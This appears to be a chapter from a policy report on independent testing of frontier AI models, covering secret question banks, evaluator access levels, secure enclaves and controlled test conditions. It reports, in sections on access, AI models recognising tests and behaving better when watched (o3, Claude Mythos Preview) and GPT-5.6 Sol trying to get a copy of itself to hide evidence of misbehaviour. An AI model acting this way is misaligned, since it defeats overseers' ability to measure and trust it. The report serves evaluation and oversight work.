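Most of FrontierMath's problems were private, but OpenAI had access to many of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission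 to reveal that OpenAI was involved, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know the details.

This is roughly as if a business school had bought most of the GMAT's questions and kept a copy. In the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI refers to a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. I see no sign in these accounts that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its competitors could not check. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to learn which kinds of mathematics to work on.

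Withholding the solutions to 50 problems was fairly weak protection. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to solve all 50 within a few months. A testing body should keep the problems themselves secret from every developer, including any that helps fund it.

### Private holdout sets

A holdout set is the questions that a test's owner keeps private when it shares the rest. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared questions, deliberately or not.

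GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones. Patel and colleagues ran their first tests before publishing any of the problems, so they could check that the two groups were equally difficult. The models' ability scores on the two groups typically differed by about 0.13, and no model showed the consistent advantage on the public problems that contamination would produce. Patel and colleagues plan to investigate any model whose two scores differ by more than twice the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance.

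A small holdout set can miss a lot of contamination. If questions are marked right or wrong and a model gets about half of them right, its scores on the shared and held-back questions would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to exceed two standard errors with 250 shared questions and 50 held back, as in FrontierMath. With 615 shared and 205 held back, as in GIM, a difference of about 8 points would be enough.

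Testing a model also exposes the holdout questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer. If the developer then trains on both groups, the difference between the scores disappears and the check can't detect the training. Patel and colleagues used APIs whose terms forbid training on the data, so the protection depends on every developer following those terms. Other developers also have to trust Meta, a competitor that holds GIM's private problems.

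### An exam with fresh questions

The proctored exam that Wohnig and colleagues propose would replace questions continuously. It rests on seven principles:

- The secret questions are either new or from an encrypted reserve.
- The sealed environment is the same for every model and keeps tamper-evident logs.
- A network of validators from different organisations writes and reviews the questions, and the rules penalise misconduct.
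- Each round retires and replaces a fixed share of the questions. The organisers may publish retired questions but never use them for new scores.
- Validators commit to the questions and answers in advance, then reveal a random sample for others to check. A proven leak leads to disqualification.
- Any genuine team can submit a model, and pays only for the computing.
- The results include separate scores for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and show how each model ranks against the others.

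Replacing only some of the questions each round is safe if the sealed environment prevents developers from recording them. If each round used the whole bank and a fifth of it was then replaced, 80% of the questions in the second round would have appeared in the first. A developer that had logged them could prepare its next model for most of the exam. PeerBench, a prototype built by Wohnig and colleagues, has this weakness because developers run their own models and receive the questions over the internet. PeerBench retires questions over time, but Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a new model's first score may be contaminated by questions used to test its developer's earlier models.

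They describe a fairer version, in which all models answer the same new questions at the same time and the organisers then discard the questions. The bank also lasts longer, because one set of 50 questions serves every model in the round. With four rounds a year, a testing body could use 250 questions per round and still write only 1,000 a year. The margin of error for a model that got 60% right would fall to about 6 points.

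The disadvantage is that a developer that finished a model at a random point between quarterly rounds would wait about six weeks on average for a score. PeerBench prioritizes immediate scores for this reason. A testing body could offer a provisional score from a small reserve of unused questions, then replace it after the next round. Scores from different rounds would also need a common scale, which the testing body could set by running the same open-weight models on every set of questions.

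Disqualification may not be a realistic punishment for a leak. GMAC could bar twelve people from its exam without much effect on anyone else, but barring a large developer could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Making the developer pay for new questions and retake the test would be easier to enforce.

### Checking a secret test

The main objection to secret questions is that outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them. The keeper might favour one developer, or the questions might be bad.

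FrontierMath shows that secret questions can contain many errors even when expert mathematicians write and vet them. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, having corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the test (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

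GMAC's trials would catch many errors of this kind, because if strong candidates do worse than weak ones on a question, the official answer is probably wrong. The method works badly when almost nobody can solve the question, because a question with a wrong official answer then looks just like a very hard one. This may be partly why FrontierMath's errors lasted so long.

Publishing results question by question would let outsiders run the same check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between models' scores on one MMLU question and their scores on the rest of the test, which suggests a good question. For two other questions, the correlation was near zero or negative. The paper also examines a simple deduction test about which animals are afraid of which. The questions fell into groups according to which animal was the right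 answer, so a model's score partly reflected a tendency to pick certain animals, which the total score alone could not have shown.

The paper recommends releasing the questions along with the results, but accepts holdout sets, access for verified researchers, or delayed release. A testing body could also number the questions and publish which ones each model got right, without publishing their text. Outsiders could then identify suspicious results by question number and ask for an explanation. But the testing body should do this only after retiring the questions, because a developer that had logged the questions and its model's answers could match them with the published marks and work out many of the correct answers.

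Releasing the questions themselves after the round is the most thorough check, because anyone can then look for mistakes or bias. The testing body would have to drop any faulty questions and recalculate every model's score, which could be embarrassing but is better than leaving the errors in place for years.

If the questions are released only later, the testing body could change them after seeing the results. To rule this out, it can publish a hash of the test file before the test. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. When the file is released, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The file should include some random text, because otherwise outsiders could guess a short answer such as "C", calculate its hash and see whether it matched.

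A hash would not show whether the testing body had given a developer an early copy. Having several teams write questions separately would help, because a developer that did unusually well on one team's questions would attract suspicion. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing the test's design too, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures this, while keeping the questions private. The College Board does this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

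Some questions can never be published, because a question about making a biological weapon, for example, would still be dangerous after it was retired. The US standards agency NIST offers a precedent, since it often keeps the data it uses to test face-recognition software secret even after testing. But someone outside the testing body should still see the dangerous questions. The second testers proposed earlier could inspect a random sample under a duty of confidentiality. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only one question in a bank of 1,000 were rigged, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including it.

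## Getting enough access to the model

A secret question bank is useful only if the testing body can put its questions to the model. GMAC has no trouble reaching candidates, because they book and sit the test themselves, and no business school can stop them. An AI testing body could do something similar by opening an ordinary account with a developer and questioning the public product.

Testing with ordinary access would answer many of buyers' questions, such as which model writes better code. It would not show what a model could do if somebody removed its safeguards, or how it behaved inside the company before release. To find that out, the testing body needs privileged access, which only the developer can grant. The comparison with the GMAT is weakest here, because the developer's reputation depends on the result and the developer also decides whether the testing body gets that access.

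### What each kind of access reveals

In a January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model by depth. Black-box access means sending the model questions and reading its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the numbers inside the model and some ability to train it further. White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and change those numbers freely.

Ordinary queries show how the product behaves for a customer. They reveal few of the developer's secrets, and anyone can make them after release. They are more valuable before release, when a bad result can still delay the launch, but then the developer has to set up a special connection. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, an evaluator using only ordinary queries can't tell whether the model lacks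 the knowledge or its safeguards are working.

Evaluators can find out what a model knows by testing it without its two kinds of safeguard. A safety filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses such requests, and evaluators call a version without this training "helpful-only". Suppose the public product answers 2% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, the same model with its filter off answers 10%, and the helpful-only version answers 70%. The model then has most of the dangerous knowledge, and safety training is the public's main protection.

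A leaked helpful-only model would assist anyone with anything, so developers have good reason to be careful with it. Some outsiders have still had this kind of access. METR presumably had it through its "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave British and American government testers several versions of their filters, with details of their design and known weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, already listed among the institute's needs a helpful-only version and safeguards it could switch off.

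The next step is to read the model's raw chain of thought. This can help show whether a wrong answer came from ignorance or deliberate underperformance, and whether the model had realized it was being tested. The second point matters because models sometimes behave better in tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. Deleting the passages in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the reasoning as well as read it, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

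A model's raw reasoning is commercially sensitive, partly because a competitor could train its own model on it. METR still read GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let METR test internal models and gave it access to the models' chains of thought.

Grey-box access includes the model's probabilities. A model writes its answer one word or fragment at a time, and at each step it gives every possible fragment a probability. Suppose a model would say "Yes" and begin a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who asked 100 times would see nothing wrong about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), whereas one who could read the probabilities would see the 0.1% chance of "Yes" on the first attempt. The developer takes a risk by sharing these probabilities, because a skilled outsider can use them to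 work out details of the model's size and design.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own examples, can show whether a dangerous ability is missing or only dormant. Safety training may suppress an ability without removing it, and further training can undo that. If the ability appears after a few hundred examples, someone who stole the model could probably bring it out too. The developer risks a leak of those examples, which would amount to instructions for getting round its safeguards. Outside evaluators have had access to both fine-tuning and probabilities, but the precedents that Charnock and colleagues cite date from 2023.

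White-box access lets an evaluator read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each answer. The evaluator can record activations while the model processes obvious tests and ordinary requests, then train a simple detector to tell the two apart. The evaluator can use the detector to look for signs that the model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic used detectors of this kind, along with another method, on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model's written reasoning mentioned a test 0.8% of the time. The detectors can be wrong, but an evaluator who can read only the written reasoning can't check for unspoken recognition.

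An evaluator who has found the internal pattern that goes with recognising a test can also suppress that pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Anthropic did that work itself. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Developers worry that a thief could use activations to reconstruct parts of the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of its assessors. Goodfire specialises in models' inner workings, so its pilot may include white-box access.

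The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has a copy of them has the model. An evaluator with its own copy could run any test for any length of time, and the developer couldn't record the questions or swap in a different version. Researchers already test open-weight models this way. For a closed model, a leak would give competitors or hostile governments the developer's most valuable asset. Even the highest level of access in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't include a copy of the weights, because evaluators can inspect activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. This protects the developer's secrets, but the developer could still record the questions or swap the version.

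Some questions concern the company more than the model, and answering them takes records and interviews. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. METR ran into a similar limit after OpenAI told it about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents. But METR said that if a later model showed less misbehavior, evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

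Company records can expose trade secrets and embarrassing decisions, so developers usually release them selectively. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the records offered include many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

### Time and technical information

An evaluator with deep access to a model can still learn little if it has only a few days. Suppose it needs three days to connect its tests and one day to check the results. Five working days then leave one day for testing and 20 leave 16, so having access for four times as long allows 16 times as much testing.

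The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. The AI Security Institute's early plan allowed one to two weeks for quick automated tests and several weeks for its most thorough ones, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour by hand.

A disadvantage of longer tests is that the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so the version evaluators received on the first day may differ noticeably from the one released a month later. The institute considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model, but acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar the proxy would have to be to the released model.

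Technical information from the developer helps evaluators use their time with the model better. If an evaluator gets a model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and learns that the developer's staff got the same model to solve 65%, it knows that its own methods are too weak. Knowing about the training data can also change how an evaluator interprets a result. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a specialised drawing language, which looked less impressive once people knew that the training data might contain many animals drawn in the same language.

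Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels described earlier, which grade whole audits.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters that can be switched off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
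| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the developer's testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations and unrestricted forms of fine-tuning | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

On this scale, a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4 falls short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues think today's developers can clearly provide AL2, because existing contracts and security measures can handle most of the risk. The levels are based on public information, so they may understate the access some evaluators have received privately.

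### Dependence without payment

Payer separation keeps a developer from cutting off a tester's income, but the developer can still cut off access to the model. The earlier calculation also applies to access if *s* is the share of a tester's planned work that one developer could stop. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as developers with which it has piloted risk assessments. If an evaluator divided its work equally among five companies, *s* would be 20%, the same as for the earlier tester with five equal clients. A harsh report would put its access at risk instead of its fees. An evaluator that developers don't pay might also lose donations, since donors presumably support it partly for its access to models they can't see.

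An exclusivity rule would greatly increase this dependence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, *s* would be 100% of an evaluator's embedded work throughout the placement.

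When developers refuse deep access, they can also distort the overall picture, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three models out of ten have a serious flaw. Deep access would reveal it 80% of the time, and ordinary queries 20% of the time. If evaluators had deep access to all ten models, they would find 2.4 of the flaws on average. If developers suspected which models were flawed and allowed only ordinary queries of those three, evaluators would find 0.6 on average, a quarter as many.

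The clearest real case of an access problem involves the AI Security Institute, which is funded by British taxpayers rather than developers but still depends on developers for the models it tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that the institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

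Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though it is accepting computing, equipment and a temporary workspace. Its staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, with access to the raw reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether to grant any further access and can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, although Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a model is being used internally.

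Transluce did negotiate some protections. It will publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but not of OpenAI itself, so it provides some check, though a weaker one than an outside regulator would.

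METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how deeper access can increase a developer's influence over an evaluator's report. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, while METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. Seeing more non-public information could therefore put more of METR's report under OpenAI's control. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

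Developers can reply that they want credible outside results and would gain nothing from obstructing them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. There is good evidence that developers mean this. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than evaluators had received in earlier projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit embedded assessors. METR also published an unwelcome, though redacted, assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. None of these cases shows an evaluator softening a finding to keep its access.

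The reply is strongest for developers that expect a good result, like the cleaner plants in Gujarat that hired strict auditors. Developers may still not want every model examined or every question asked. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". By November the offer was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI had not pre-approved contacted Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages.

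OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It may well do so. But an arrangement based on goodwill can also shrink without OpenAI breaking any contract, as Altman's promise did within about two months.

### Ways to secure access

Any remedy has to address developers' reasonable fear of leaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and weights and training data need protection. Evaluators can partly address this concern with their own security measures. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes measures such as restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. The AI Security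 Institute has used code names for companies and for individual tests.

A legal right of access is the most direct answer to a refusal. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as at least AL1. Others could interpret it differently, so a stronger law would specify which versions of a model the testing body can see, for how many days, and with which records.

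Such a fixed list would soon be out of date, though. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggested a rule that would adjust itself: if at least ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. In a law, a government-approved auditor would take METR's place. The rule would cover internal models long before release. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Under that proposal, a developer that tested its models superficially would have to give outsiders very little access, so it would work best alongside a legal minimum.

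Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted requirement could also go too far and compromise the models' security. A law that let any licensed auditor demand a copy of the weights would create many more places they could be stolen from.

Contracts are quicker to arrange than laws. If the developer and the testing body sign one before testing begins, the developer can't change the terms after seeing early results. The contract should say what happens if the developer ends the test early. For example, if access stopped on day eight of twenty, the testing body could have the right to publish its partial results and the date access ended. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, as long as the contract sets a deadline.

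But Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators have little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to sign without consequences. The council of buyers proposed earlier would help, since a developer that refused to work with its testing body would risk losing sales.

Placing evaluators in the developer's offices gives the best view of company records and of models in training. It also makes them dependent on the developer for equipment and contacts, and they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams at work. This might prevent leaks, but staff would probably say less about a safety problem with a colleague listening. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of such access useful. A partial answer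 is to agree beforehand which claims the evaluators will check, since six weeks of reading transcripts could otherwise produce only general impressions.

Government testers can use secret information about weapons and threats that private evaluators can't see, and OpenAI and Anthropic have trusted them with details of their filters. But developers can refuse government testers who have no legal right of access, just as they can refuse anyone else. Governments may also keep the results to themselves. After a campaign group sued, the US government released 132 pages of records on its secret framework for evaluating frontier models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the records disclosed very little.

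A legal minimum of access, with a standard contract for the details, seems to be the best basis for a testing body. Embedded staff could examine company records under that contract, and governments could handle the most dangerous questions. None of this would stop a developer from reading the secret questions, so the testing body would also need a technical way to prevent that.

### Testing without revealing secrets

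Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*ᴅ be the information the developer wants to keep private, and *R*ᴇ the information the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (*P*ᴅ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅). The model's activations, for example, may belong to both. Similarly, *P*ᴇ is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*ᴅ is what the developer requires. The problem is mutual if these two sets also overlap.

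The evaluator's questions may belong to both *P*ᴇ and *R*ᴅ. A developer that lends out a helpful-only model will want to check that nobody is using it to plan an attack, and the obvious way is to read what the evaluator types. With an API, the developer can read all of it. Some developers promise customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, worried about leaks, so they ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set.

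A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the questions, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave replaces some of that trust with hardware. It is a sealed area of a computer chip in which a program can work on data that nobody outside can read, including the computer's owner. A testing body could use one to put 250 secret questions to a secret model as follows:

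1. The two sides agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the questions, marks the answers and reports only the total. Both inspect the program and record its hash, the short code described earlier.
2. A computer loads the program into the enclave. The chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it recorded. If they match, the enclave is running the agreed program.
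4. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the testing body does the same with its questions and answers. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test, and the model gets 150 questions right.
6. The enclave reports "150 out of 250" with a hash of the weights file, then erases everything else.

Both parties learn the score without the developer seeing the questions or the testing body seeing the weights. The score itself reveals almost nothing, because a total between 0 and 250 carries at most about 8 bits of information, whereas a trillion 8-bit weights would take up eight trillion bits. The hash of the weights also identifies exactly which snapshot was tested.

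Testing a model inside a secure enclave has worked only on a small scale. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which Trask and colleagues ran a benchmark this way but had to disclose the model's architecture (its internal design) to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably. A frontier model runs across many chips, so the system would also have to protect the connections between them.

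Other limits would remain even if the engineering improved. A program that reports only a total can't show why a model failed, and an evaluator looking for unexpected misbehaviour needs to read one answer before choosing the next question. The program could show the answers only to the evaluator, but then the developer again couldn't tell how the evaluator was using its helpful-only model. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The hash identifies the file that was tested, but it doesn't prove that customers are using the same file unless the developer also runs its public service in enclaves.

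Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that would let a developer prove it had run an agreed test correctly without revealing the model's weights. But in the designs that Bucknall and colleagues examined, the developer sees the whole test, so the proofs protect only the developer's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a developer was not logging an evaluator's questions.

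Hiding a test from the developer can also make the test worse. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. A testing body could get some of this benefit by explaining its general methods beforehand while keeping the questions secret. Enclaves would therefore suit the common core test, with its fixed questions and marks, better than the second tester's open-ended search for dangers.

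### What an ordinary account can test

Many useful claims can be checked with an ordinary customer's account. The table sorts some claims that developers make, or that buyers and regulators might want to check, by whether such an account is enough.

| Claim | Is a customer's account enough? | What else the testing body needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers 80% of a set of legal questions correctly | Yes | Nothing |
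| Model A writes better code than model B | Yes | Nothing |
| The public product refuses nearly all of a set of dangerous requests | Mostly | Permission to send them, so that the developer doesn't close the account |
| The next model is safe to release | No | Access before release, and enough time |
| The model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon | No | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning |
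| The model behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test | Only partly | Raw reasoning, activations and the ability to alter them |
| The developer monitors all its internal AI agents | No | Company records and interviews with staff |

The GMAT model fits the first two claims well because they are about ability, which is also what a school wants to know about a GMAT candidate. The candidate knows she is sitting an exam, but this does no harm, because she has every reason to do her best and can't fake an ability she lacks. However, an AI model that recognises a test of its behaviour could pass by behaving well until the test is over.

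For testing claims about the public product, an ordinary account has an advantage over privileged access. A testing body can open accounts under other names, so the developer can't easily refuse the test or supply a special version. The developer could still log the questions, so the testing body would have to replace them regularly. Limits on customer requests might also slow the test, though using several accounts would help.

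A testing body could start on these claims without waiting for a law or any developer's consent. If a developer refused the access needed to test one of the other claims, the testing body should mark that claim "not tested" and state what the developer had refused. Otherwise, a buyer might mistake a model that nobody could examine for one in which examiners had found nothing wrong.

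## Running the test under controlled conditions

Once it has questions and access to a model, a testing body has to run the exam so that readers can tell which model earned the score, and how. GMAC provides the same assurance about human candidates mostly by controlling the test room. Its *GMAT Exam Security* describes the routine at a test centre. Staff check the candidate's government-issued ID, photograph her and scan the veins in her palm. She leaves her belongings in a locker. Proctors watch the session, cameras and microphones record it, and GMAC analyses the results afterwards for signs of fraud.

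Each of these controls has a counterpart in AI testing, though some take a very different form.

| GMAT control | What it guards against | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document, photograph and palm scan | An impostor | Proof that the tested snapshot is the one customers use |
| The same time limit for everyone | An unfair advantage | Fixed rules on prompts, tools and computing budget |
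| Limits on retakes | Repeating the exam until a lucky score comes up | Limits on how many variants a developer can submit |
| Lockers, or a secure browser for online exams | Outside help | A sealed environment, usually without internet access |
| Proctors and recordings | Cheating during the exam | Complete logs, stored where the model can't alter them |
| Analysis of the results | Cheating that nobody saw | A search of the model's transcripts for shortcuts |

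### Proving which model took the test

One way to cheat on the GMAT is to pay somebody else to take it. GMAC compares each candidate's palm scan with the scans it already holds, so it can catch a professional impostor who returns under a new name. It can then bar the impostor and the candidate who hired them.

A model's name identifies it much less reliably than a palm scan identifies a test taker. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an experimental version reached second place on LMArena (now Arena), where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that the experimental version was a variant for conversation, not the one Meta had made available. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind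 in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the high score before it added the public version. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it for this kind of vote. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model.

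In Meta's defence, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had correctly labelled the model "Experimental". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have noticed. But someone who chose the model from the leaderboard would have expected second-place quality and downloaded a version that ranked much lower.

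LMArena tightened its policy the following month. Under the version in LMArena (2025), the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A company that hosts another company's model must keep the model version fixed while the leaderboard lists it. The policy doesn't state this condition for developers that host their own models, which is the more important case for frontier AI.

With an open-weight model, a testing body can publish a hash of the file it tested, so that users can confirm they have the same model. For a closed model, this would work only if the developer also ran its public service in secure enclaves.

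A cheaper check is to give the same prompts to the tested snapshot and, after release, to the public product through an ordinary account. Retired questions will do, because the aim is to compare the two models rather than to measure their ability. If each model answers 1,000 questions and gets about 60% right, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 4 percentage points. The testing body could also compare the length and style of the answers, which would probably have been enough to tell the two versions of Maverick apart.

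A difference between the tested snapshot and the public version wouldn't prove fraud. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that companies serving the same underlying model can deliver materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The public product may also have a safety filter that the tested snapshot lacked. The developer should have a chance to explain the difference, and if it can't, the testing body should withdraw the score and test the public version.

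### Giving every model the same conditions

Everyone who takes the GMAT gets 45 minutes for each of its three sections, except candidates with an approved accommodation, such as extra time for a disability. A time limit wouldn't mean much for a model, because the same model runs faster on better chips. The model's score depends far more on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to draw out its full ability. Much of this is in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake.

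These choices can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives an example from hacking exercises that the AI Security Institute ran. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed the model's earlier work to keep the important parts available.

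The effect also appears outside hacking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, arranged in groups of four close variants. A model's score was the share of groups in which it got every variant right on each of four tries. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, increased its score from 35.3% to 67.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. For a few other models the setting made almost no difference, so a testing body can't correct for it by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

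Identical conditions aren't always fair. A testing body could test two models in a standard setup, and then in the best setup it can find for each.

| | Standard setup | Best setup found |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 66% | 70% |

A buyer with no time to experiment should probably choose B, but a regulator concerned about what a skilled criminal could do should worry more about A.

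The International Network handles this by separating how answers are marked from how they are produced. Marking should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about its ability. OpenAI similarly recommends a fixed setup for comparing models and the strongest credible setup for estimating a capability. For testing safeguards, it recommends the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. A testing body could publish both columns of the table, provided it labelled them clearly.

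Someone has to choose the harness for the standard setup. OpenAI suggests that its open-source Codex CLI could be a shared harness for comparing coding agents. It also asks evaluators to run OpenAI's models in Codex at least once, which is reasonable because customers often use them that way. But a harness built by one competitor may suit its own models best. OpenAI's playbook also allows for several standard harnesses chosen in advance, which seems safer for a common exam. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses, and when it switched testing software, it retested models so that old and new scores would be comparable.

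An evaluator who adjusts the prompts until the score goes up may only have found prompts that suit those particular questions. The International Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator experiments by hand on two to five questions, then tunes the setup on 70–80% of the full set and reports the score on the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at during tuning.

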